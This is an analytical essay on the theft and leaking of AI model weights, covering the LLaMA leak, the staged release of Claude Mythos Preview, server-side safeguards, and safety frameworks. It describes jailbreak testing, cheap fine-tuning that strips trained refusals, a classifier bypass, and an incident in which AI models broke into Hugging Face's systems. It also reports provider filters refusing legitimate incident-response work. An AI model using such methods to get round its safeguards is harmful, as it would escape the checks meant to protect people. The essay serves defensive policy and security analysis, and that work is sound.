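Mistral had built the model on Llama 2 so that it could start work quickly with a few selected customers. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that even this reduced version of an old model equalled or beat Mixtral, the company's strongest open model, in most early tests by users, and that on one benchmark only GPT-4 scored higher. Mistral knew which customer was responsible, whereas Meta never publicly identified anyone. Both companies had let the weights leave their own servers, and so depended on the care and honesty of people they did not employ.

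### What a licence is worth against someone with a copy

Meta's notices rested on its claim to own the copyright in LLaMA. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that US law supports such a claim. Copyright protects what a human author creates, and the US Copyright Office requires a person to have had creative control over the work. A developer chooses the training data and the method, but an automated process sets the values of the billions of weights. US copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights arguably consist entirely of these.

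One objection compares weights to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Courts treat word-for-word copying of object code as infringement, even though people cannot read it. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is translated from a program that a person wrote, while weights have no such original. Copyright probably does protect the software that runs a model, but users can easily replace that software.

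European law may protect developers better. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) also finds copyright in weights doubtful because they lack an author, but suggests that the separate database right could cover them, since it protects investment and doesn't require an author. The same leaked file might then be protected in France but free to copy in the United States.

A licence can also be enforced as a contract, but only against people who agreed to it. Meta could have sued an approved researcher who broke the terms, if it could prove who had done so. Somebody who downloaded the torrent had never agreed to Meta's terms. Henderson and Lemley add that people regularly re-upload models with the terms changed or missing, so a later user may not know that the original terms existed.

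US courts also disagree about whether a contract can forbid copying that copyright law allows. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced such a contract, reasoning that a contract binds only its parties, whereas copyright binds everyone. In 2022, another appeals court rejected a similar claim by the lyrics site Genius, which accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. According to Henderson and Lemley, no model developer had sought damages or a court order for a breach of its terms by December 2024, despite many clear violations.

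Meta had another reason to be cautious, because a lawsuit over LLaMA would have drawn attention to a conflict in its position on copyright. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* cites Business Insider as pointing out that the company had used copyright to protect its own model while arguing against the claims of others.

A doubtful claim can still be effective against someone the developer can find. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, a summary of a forum post, describes a free-software project that removed its Llama derivatives in 2026 after receiving a notice on Meta's behalf. A company that wants investors and customers has even more to lose, and will usually avoid a model it has no licence for. A licence therefore still protects some of the developer's business after copies become public, because larger competitors cannot openly sell the same model. It does much less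 to prevent misuse, since people already committing fraud are unlikely to worry about breaching a licence, and the developer cannot pursue a government whose secret copy it does not know about.

### Harm then and now

Soon after the leak, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish told people to expect large amounts of personalised spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two researchers quoted by The Verge, replied that people had been predicting a wave of malicious use of language models for some time and that there seemed to be no documented cases. They did not count students' cheating or error-filled journalism, because neither is meant to cause harm.

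Three months later the senators had little to add. They cited people who used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. They also cited Alpaca, which Stanford took offline soon after its release because it gave false and troubling answers. Finally, they showed that LLaMA would write a letter from a supposed son asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. This shows that LLaMA lacked a safeguard, but not that anyone had used it to commit fraud.

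The lack of documented harm is only moderate evidence that there was none. A company that hosts a model can search its logs for abuse, but nobody has logs of what people did with LLaMA on their own machines, and a reader can't tell from a scam letter which model wrote it. Still, the extra harm was probably small, because LLaMA could do little that a patient scammer couldn't do by hand, and by July a better model was available to everyone.

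A leak of a current frontier model would be more dangerous than the LLaMA leak, mainly because the model is more capable. LLaMA wrote plausible text, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a well-defended test network by itself. Meta could make its leaked model obsolete by publishing a better one. A developer that withholds a model because it is dangerous cannot do this, and would have to wait for defenders to catch up. Whoever had the leaked copy could also train away its refusals.

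A leaked model's large size would help its developer limit its use. Kimi K3 has about 43 times as many weights as the largest LLaMA. Most users of a leaked model that large would depend on a hosting company, which is easier to find than a person with a laptop. Takedown notices and licence claims might therefore achieve more than they did in 2023, but they would not stop a criminal group with its own servers, or a host in a country whose courts would not enforce them.

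The two leaks are much weaker evidence of how likely a theft is. Meta gave LLaMA's weights to outside researchers and Mistral gave an early model to customers, so neither leak tested the defences around a model that outsiders never receive.

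## Claude Mythos Preview in 2026: staged release when a copy can skip the stages

Meta's licence for LLaMA failed because the weights had left the company's servers. A developer can avoid this by keeping the weights on its own servers and limiting who may send requests to the model. A staged release like this gives the developer time to watch for misuse and correct faults before widening access, and gives the people who will have to defend against the model time to prepare.

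Staged release goes back to GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it published a small version with 124 million weights and held back the full model of 1.5 billion. Versions with 355 million and 774 million weights followed in May and August, and the full model in November. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that the stages were meant to allow time to assess the models, discuss their effects on society and evaluate each stage. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues report minimal evidence of misuse during the nine months in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). Secrecy alone could not keep others from having such a model, because by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

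OpenAI also gave the unreleased versions to research partners, some of whom received the model itself under an agreement not to pass it on. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that more partners meant a greater risk of premature release through "hacks and leaks". In 2022, the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked 12 days after its developer, Stability AI, began offering a hosted version, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Stability AI had planned to publish the weights later.

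Anthropic staged the release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 mainly to give defenders a head start over attackers. That head start lasts only while attackers lack the model, so a theft of the weights could end it. Even after a theft, a developer can still watch its own early users and correct the hosted version.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, programs that turn a flaw into an attack. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced two in several hundred attempts. Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview for this. The skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, which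 also made the model better at repairing flaws.

Carlini and colleagues expect such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. They compare the models to fuzzers, programs that feed huge amounts of random input to software until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard tool of defence. In the short term, attackers could come out ahead if laboratories release the models carelessly. Project Glasswing, the programme that gave early access to Mythos Preview, was meant to help defenders through that period.

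Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations got access. The figure of 40 in many news reports covers only this second group, and the total was about 50. Anthropic chose organisations that build or maintain critical software, and gave them access to the model for defensive work on their own and open-source programs. They could use it through Anthropic's API or three cloud services, so none of them needed the weights except the companies hosting the model.

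On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners it could affect more than 100 million people. New partners had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Mosk (2026) points out in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* that Anthropic's existing terms excluded companies based in, or majority-owned from, China or Russia. Independent researchers who look for flaws in other companies' software did not get access either.

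Anthropic planned to release other models of the same class to the public once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model. On 22 May it wrote that no company, including itself, had strong enough safeguards. It later worked on this problem with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months of June, so the head start would be short even without theft. On 6 October, six months after the launch, Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into a programme with three levels of access, for which security professionals can apply.

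### What the partners found and fixed

The partners found flaws faster than anyone could repair them. Anthropic's 22 May update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's delivery network, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

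Anthropic was also scanning more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. By 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger on 2 November, with only 217 marked as fixed. Fifteen of those fixes had come since early September.

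These numbers cover only part of the project, though VulnCheck, a security company, treats them as a sign that it failed. The ledger lists what Anthropic reports to open-source projects, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), so it leaves out repairs that Microsoft or Cisco make to their own products. Many of the findings may turn out to be wrong or trivial, since people had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 by October, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

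Mosk's study gives a better view of the partners' own software, using public records of software flaws up to October 2026. It compares the twelve launch partners (counting Anthropic) and IBM, which joined in May, with 267 Chinese firms that could not get the model. Relative to the Chinese firms, those with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, an increase of about 36 per firm per month. They disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws and took no longer than before to fix reported ones.

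Publishing a flaw can help attackers, but Mosk found no sign that the extra disclosures did. Before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4% of these firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, mostly because attackers were already using a smaller share of the flaws when the firms disclosed them. But the number of exploited flaws did not change, so much of the fall may reflect the larger number of flaws disclosed. The study is therefore stronger evidence that early access did no harm than that it reduced attacks. It also cannot show whether users installed the repairs.

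No attacker is publicly known to have had the weights during this period, so these results show what staged release can do while the model stays secret. The steady number of exploited flaws is mild evidence that no large criminal group was using a stolen copy against these firms, although a government using one quietly might not show up in such records.

### The unauthorised users of April

A group on the chat service Discord used Mythos Preview without authorization from launch day, getting in through the environment of a vendor that worked with Anthropic. The group had been using the model regularly for two weeks when Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported the breach on 21 April. As proof, the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

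Anthropic said it was investigating the report. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports its statement that there was no evidence the access had affected Anthropic's core systems or extended beyond the vendor's environment. The group apparently had no interest in attacks. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*, citing Bloomberg, reports that it had been "building simple websites".

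The group gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview, but nothing public suggests that it copied the weights. Anthropic had cut off the group's access by 28 April, and the restricted stage could then go on as planned. However, someone who had copied the weights on 7 April could still be running the model today.

The episode raises doubts about how quickly a developer would notice a worse breach. Anthropic said it was investigating a report, so the company may have learned of the access from journalists after two weeks. Use of a stolen copy would be even harder to notice, because it would leave no requests in the developer's logs.

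David Lindner, the security executive who commented on the breach, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He thought each addition to the group made it more likely that the model would reach someone who shouldn't have it. This is a good argument about access breaches, because each partner adds accounts and passwords that an outsider could misuse. It applies less to weight theft, because a partner that uses the API has no copy of the weights. The risk of theft depends more on how many companies host the model, how many employees can access the weights and how well each site guards them.

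### How long a head start lasts if thieves keep trying

A simple calculation gives a sense of how much theft would shorten the defenders' head start. Suppose the restricted stage lasts T months and thieves succeed at a constant rate of h per month. The chance that nobody has stolen a copy by month t is then e^(−ht). Averaging this over the stage gives the expected share of it that passes without a stolen copy:

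(1 − e^(−hT)) / (hT)

For a six-month stage, the share is about 94% if h is 0.02 and 32% if h is 0.5. A rate of 0.02 means roughly a 2% chance of theft in any one month, and a rate of 0.5 means about 39%, since 1 − e^(−0.5) is 0.39. Nobody has measured the real rate, so these two values only illustrate what happens if theft is rare or routine.

| Theft rate per month (h) | 3-month stage | 6-month stage | 12-month stage |
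|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 97% | 94% | 89% |
| 0.1 | 86% | 75% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 32% | 17% |

Multiplying the share by T gives the expected number of months without a stolen copy. At a rate of 0.02, extending the stage from six months to twelve raises this number from about 5.7 to 10.7. If theft is routine, at a rate of 0.5, the same extension raises it only from 1.9 to 2.0, so the developer gains about three days while everyone outside the programme waits another six months.

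In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) use game theory to work out how long a stage should last, assuming nobody steals the model. In their game, a laboratory decides how many weeks to give defenders a new model before attackers get it. The two sides then race to exploit or repair the same flaws. After finding a flaw, an attacker only has to write an exploit, but a defender has to write, test and ship a repair and wait for users to install it, which takes longer. Giving both sides a better model at the same time speeds up both, but the attacker still tends to finish first, so defenders benefit only while they have a better model than the attackers.

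For Mythos Preview, the best stage in the game lasts 24 weeks (168 days) when attackers and defenders race over two flaws. It reduces the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with releasing the model to everyone at once. With only one flaw, the best stage lasts 12 weeks. These numbers are illustrative, because Landolt and colleagues chose the cost of delay themselves and had a language model, playing five kinds of security expert, estimate how capable each AI model was. The game also assumes that attackers lack the new model for the whole stage, so h is zero. A theft would give the thief the same model as the defenders, while the laboratory and its excluded customers would still bear the cost of the delay. The best stage would probably be shorter if the laboratory expected thefts.

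The formula assumes a constant rate of theft, which is unlikely. The announcement would have raised the rate by showing potential thieves how valuable the model was, and better security during the stage would lower it again. The model could also have been stolen before the stage officially began, because some partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before 7 April.

The formula also gives every day of the head start the same value. When Anthropic announced the model, over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unfixed, so a copy stolen that week would have been far more useful than one stolen after months of repairs. The formula treats any theft as ending the head start over every attacker, although a copy held by one government would leave defenders ahead of all the others. It also leaves out rivals, whose comparable models would end the head start without any theft.

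### When attackers have the model and defenders don't

The inversion argument against staged release is that keeping the model restricted may do more harm than good if attackers are already using a stolen copy. The restriction no longer stops those attackers, but it keeps honest people from using the model to defend themselves.

The April breach was harmless, but it let a Discord group use Mythos Preview while the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect critical US systems, had no access to it, according to an Axios report cited by Tech Brew. The National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, reportedly did have access. If the outsiders had been hostile, they could have used the model for two weeks before CISA got to try it.

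Far more defenders were outside the programme than in it. In June, when Anthropic was giving access to about 200 organisations, it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Mosk counts about 7,200 outside people and teams credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving defenders better access to AI than attackers, separates critical organisations with weak security from "keystone defenders". Glasswing began mostly with keystone defenders, while hospitals and small utilities are closer to the group with weak security.

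But excluded defenders lose out only if they could have used the model well. Open-source maintainers already had more reports than they could handle, so a tool that found more flaws might not have helped them much. Companies that repair their own code can make better use of one. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic product used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to customers fixing their own software. Software companies outside Glasswing that had engineers ready to make repairs probably lost the most by waiting.

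One reply to the inversion argument is that early access still helps the defenders who get it. If the model is stolen in the fourth month, the flaws that partners fixed in the first three stay fixed, and everyone who installs the repaired software benefits. Other software seems to have benefited too. Outside researchers who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, but about two and a half times as many in other companies' code, according to Mosk. They had moved to software that the partners' AI was not already searching.

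The protection is incomplete, because once a repair is published, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw, then attack users who haven't updated. A thief with Mythos Preview could probably do this faster than other attackers. After a theft, the partners' customers would have less time to install each repair, though they would still be safer than if nobody had found the flaw.

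The strength of the inversion argument also depends on who has the copy. A government with a secret copy would probably save it for valuable targets, since conspicuous attacks could give the theft away. Opening the model to everyone in response would give it to many criminals who still lacked it, so the restriction remains worthwhile against them even though it has failed against that government. The case for ending the restriction is much stronger if criminal groups have copies, because their usual victims include the smaller organisations that the programme left out.

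After a public leak, the restriction offers only a little protection. Many attackers could not afford the hardware to run a leaked copy, but they could use a hosted model without safeguards if it were open to everyone. Giving many more vetted defenders access would therefore be a better response than opening the model to everyone at once.

A shorter and wider first stage would reduce the harm in all three situations, including those in which the developer never learns of the theft. But a stage shorter than about eleven weeks would end before many of the first repairs had taken full effect. Anthropic reports that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview take an average of two weeks to patch, and Landolt and colleagues assume that a patch then takes nine weeks to reach every user. A three-month stage would leave enough time for this, and even at a theft rate of 0.5, about half of the stage would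 pass without a stolen copy.

Admitting more partners to the first stage makes access breaches more likely, as Lindner warned, but the developer can end those. It need not make weight theft more likely if the new partners use the existing hosts. The harder problem is choosing whom to admit. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral "staged release board" choose early users. The board's original purpose was to keep outside auditors from depending on the developer's goodwill. Anthropic also thinks an independent body might be the right place to run work like Glasswing in the medium term. Such a body could admit an agency like CISA without waiting for the developer to invite it. It could also decide in advance what evidence of theft would justify admitting the next group early. That would help after a public leak or a wave of criminal attacks, but not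 if a state secretly held a copy.

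## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: usage rules and safeguards that a stolen copy leaves behind

On 9 June 2026, two months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. The company now relied mainly on safeguards to prevent misuse, and less on a list of approved users.

Anthropic sells what it describes as the same underlying model under two names, at the same price. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, and Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners who already had Mythos Preview. Fable 5 has safeguards against cyberattacks, dangerous biology and chemistry, and distillation. Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards for the Glasswing partners. It also planned a programme for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones.

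Anthropic can offer these combinations because most of the safeguards run on servers around the model and are not in the weights. If the two products share all their weights, as Anthropic's description suggests, someone who copied Fable 5 would also have Mythos 5, without passing any vetting.

### Six layers around one model

| Layer | Where it works | After a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | In the contract with the customer | Absent, because the thief never agreed to them |
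| Identity checks | At sign-up or application | Absent, because the thief does not sign up |
| Input and output classifiers | In separate models on the servers | Absent, unless the thief chooses to run similar ones |
| 30-day retention and monitoring | On the servers | Absent |
| Account bans | On the servers | Absent |
| Trained refusals | In the weights | Present, but the thief can remove them by fine-tuning |

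By themselves, the terms of use only set out what Anthropic forbids customers to do and give it grounds to act against anyone who breaks them.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites Anthropic's identity verification policy for Claude as an example of user screening. Anthropic also vets the organisations that get Mythos 5. But it cannot check everything about a user, even on its own service. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), when a government order in June barred foreign nationals from both models, the company suspended access for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

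The classifiers probably do the most to prevent misuse. They are separate, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of danger. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, Anthropic tells the user and has Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model, answer instead. To leave a margin for error, Anthropic set the classifiers to flag many requests that are probably harmless. At launch they sent most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, though they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions overall.

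The classifiers performed well in early tests. One outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks (ways of wording a request to get past safeguards), and it complied with none. Outside testers also spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial. All these testers had to go through Anthropic's servers. A thief would send requests straight to the model and get the abilities that the classifiers block, which are the ones Fable 5 has and Opus 4.8 lacks.

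Anthropic also began keeping all traffic to models of this class for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' clouds. This lets it find attacks spread over many requests, none of which looks alarming alone. The new policy overrode some business customers' contracts under which Anthropic kept nothing, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic promised to log all human access to the data, not to train models on it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. In September it added protections for businesses that it considers equivalent to keeping nothing but that still let it police misuse, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

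The records could also help expose a theft. If an attack looks as if it was carried out with Fable 5 but does not appear in the records, somebody may have run the model elsewhere or used another model of similar ability. But Anthropic would usually have to search within 30 days, and many intrusions take longer than that to discover.

Account bans and rate limits also work only on the servers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists rate limits among the controls that a developer loses once a model's weights are published.

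### How long trained refusals last

Anthropic also trains its models to decline dangerous requests. The effects of this training are in the weights, so a stolen copy still refuses some of them. This might delay a thief who has no experience with fine-tuning.

Safety training has been cheap to undo since at least 2023. Meta had invested heavily in making Llama 2-Chat safe, but Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish undid that work for less than $200 with a single chip, as they report in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023). The altered model refused 5 of 783 harmful requests, compared with 744 for the original, and its scores on two tests of general ability did not fall. A year later, the cost for a model of the same size was under $2.50, according to *Badllama 3* (2024).

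Researchers have since proposed dozens of ways to make refusals harder to remove. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they work by subjecting 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering. It counted a result only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a badly damaged model is of little use to an attacker. It then rated the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully, specifically and convincingly the model complied.

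All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. Five had extra defences built in, but the most effective of these lowered the worst score by only 0.12. The model with that defence was also much weaker before any tampering, scoring about 0.18 on the general test compared with 0.45 for the undefended version. Hossain and colleagues cite a review in which developers often reported that their defences withstood thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, while outside testers found that the best ones lasted only several hundred.

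Most of the models in the study have 8 billion weights or fewer, so the results may not carry over exactly to a frontier model hundreds of times larger. But early tests on models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights gave similar results. The cost of fine-tuning is also unlikely to protect a larger model. Renting 64 accelerators at $3 an hour each costs about $4,600 a day. Fine-tuning needs more memory than running a model, so the true cost could be several times higher, but a thief who can afford to run the copy for a month can afford that too.

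Anthropic's safety tests of Fable 5 also would not show how a fine-tuned copy behaves. Toh and Jain point out that an evaluation covers one version of a model and provides little information about the versions other people derive from it.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A thief can remove a model's refusals with little effort because the model still has the knowledge it was trained to withhold. If the developer removes dangerous material from the data before training, the model never learns it, so the thief has to find that material and train the model on it.

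O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For the most strictly filtered one, they discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list related to such biology, which removed about 8% of the main training text. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as models whose safeguards were added after training.

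A finer filter may work even better. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. The models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so the study tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping the rest of biology. The largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were removed, the equivalent figure was only about one-thirtieth. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for frontier models. More recently, *DETER* (2026) explored using the excluded material during training to make that material harder for a model to learn later.

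Given these results, data filtering is the only safeguard described here that would still seriously hinder a thief. But O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in the request, and that one combined attack defeated every defence they tried. They also concede that 10,000 steps is not very much, since anyone equipped to do 100 can probably continue for longer at little extra cost. They expect good training material to be the bigger obstacle. The relatively harmless documents and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material may be much harder to assemble. That could deter many criminal groups, but a government with its own weapons scientists may already have such material.

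O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies. Mythos Preview's skill at attacking software came with its general skill at coding, so a developer probably could not filter out the attack skill without making the model worse at coding.

The main difficulty is that some customers need the dangerous ability. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 because defenders want a model that can find and exploit flaws. A developer could train one model on all the data and another on filtered data, but that is very expensive at the frontier. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) proposes a cheaper method. The developer adds small modules to a model and trains each one mainly on a single sensitive subject. Removing a module later removes most of the model's knowledge of that subject.

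Roland and colleagues tried this on a model of 800 million weights, with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. After a module was removed, its knowledge was about as hard to restore as it was in a model trained on filtered data. In tests on models of up to 5 billion weights, the gap between removed and retained knowledge widened as the models grew. But the restoration attempts used only about half a million tokens, and Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the knowledge. For cybersecurity, they measured how well the model predicted the text of research papers, which doesn't show whether it can break into a network.

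*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) suggests that a developer could use modules to run the public version without the sensitive knowledge and keep the full version for trusted users. Anyone who stole the public version would then get a less dangerous model. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by contrast, the weights that serve the public contain the full ability.

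The developer would still have to guard the modules. Each one in the 800-million-weight model has about 49 million weights, roughly 6% of the total, so a thief who already had the rest could copy a module quickly. But only a few trusted users would need it, so the developer could keep it at one well-protected site with a tight limit on outgoing data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the sensitive knowledge instead in a database that the model can search only when it is working for a trusted user. A thief would then have to steal the database as well.

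### A rule for honest customers

After a theft, the people most constrained by Anthropic's usage policy would increasingly be honest ones. The policy would still apply to people who buy access from Anthropic, and Anthropic would still block some of their requests and store their traffic. Whoever had the stolen copy could ignore the policy and run the model without either safeguard.

Hugging Face was in much this position in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into its systems during a test. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions by sending it to frontier models through commercial APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face complained that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".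 Its staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and did in hours what would usually take days. They ran the model on Hugging Face's own machines, so the passwords and keys mentioned in the log stayed inside the company.

Before Hugging Face knew what had attacked it, the company remarked that "the attacker was bound by no usage policy". The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* later reported that the attackers included an unreleased OpenAI model running without the standard safety filters. Nobody had stolen that model, but Hugging Face faced a frontier model without filters while its own tools refused to help, and the same could happen after a theft.

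David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, drew a broader conclusion from the episode, arguing that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). This is a good argument about reading attack logs, which GLM-5.2 did well. It is much weaker for writing new exploits, because Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at this than any other model, and removing its safeguards would give attackers something they could not get elsewhere. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, whose business depends on open models, told Forlini that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers. But Hugging Face wrote in its own disclosure that the incident is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

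Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack. This is sensible whether or not anyone steals weights, though a small organisation may struggle to pay for the hardware. If the attacker has a stolen frontier model, the defender's open-weight model would also be some months behind it.

Vetting defenders in advance would avoid that disadvantage. OpenAI let Hugging Face use its models without the restrictive filters through a trusted access programme, but only after the incident. A hospital or small software company that has not applied before an attack is unlikely to get approval during it.

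Developers can also make the filters more precise. Axios reports that with Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic expected 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions, and about 60% fewer on cybersecurity for some users. One company founder told Axios that his users had wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. If a developer learned that criminals were trading copies of its model, it would have more reason to make such changes quickly, because blocking a borderline request would prevent less harm.

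### Imperfect safeguards and no safeguards

Critics can object that theft changes little, because people get past safeguards on hosted models too. Rathi and Radford write that even classifiers can be defeated by jailbreaks that are easy to find, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. If a determined attacker can misuse the hosted version of Fable 5, stealing the weights may not be worth the trouble.

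Anthropic's stated aim, however, is to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough for it to notice and stop them before anyone uses them on a large scale. Even weak monitoring can catch a long attack. Suppose an attacker has a working jailbreak and Anthropic notices only 5% of the harmful requests that get through. The chance that 100 such requests all go unnoticed is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. This assumes that detections are independent, which is too optimistic because a trick that fools the monitoring once will often fool it again. Keeping the traffic for 30 days partly makes up for this, because Anthropic can search it again after learning what to look for. Anthropic cannot notice any requests made to a stolen copy, however many there are.

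A developer can also repair a hosted model's safeguards. In June, Amazon researchers reported a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code, so the bypass probably helped attackers little. By the end of the month, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags customers' harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

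Anthropic and several partners are drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which helps show how much worse a theft would be. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. A stolen copy of Fable 5 with its refusals trained away would score high on the first three, and on the fourth too if it leaked publicly. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic proposes to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms their severity, but it could deploy them only on servers that run its own copy.

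## Company safety frameworks and the EU Code of Practice: weight security as a stated condition

Safeguards on a developer's server do not restrict someone who has stolen the model's weights, so the largest developers also set security requirements for the weights themselves. These requirements appear in their frontier safety frameworks, which set out how a company will handle models that could help cause a catastrophe. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but laws in California, New York and the EU have since built on them, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* from GovAI, a research institute on AI governance.

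A framework consists mainly of if-then rules. The company names a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. If a model reaches the threshold, the company needs safeguards against misuse of its products and security against theft of the weights. The safeguards depend on the security. Before a general release, Anthropic has testers try to misuse the model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says a model with public weights might be unable to pass this testing, because fine-tuning probably removes safeguards easily.

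### The attackers Anthropic set out to stop

Anthropic activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) as a precaution in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model needed the stronger protections.

The deployment half of ASL-3 introduced the classifiers that Anthropic later extended for Fable 5. The security half required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic spelt out what it meant by "most":

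- In scope were hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees without access to the systems that process the weights, and state programmes that use known methods against many targets at once.
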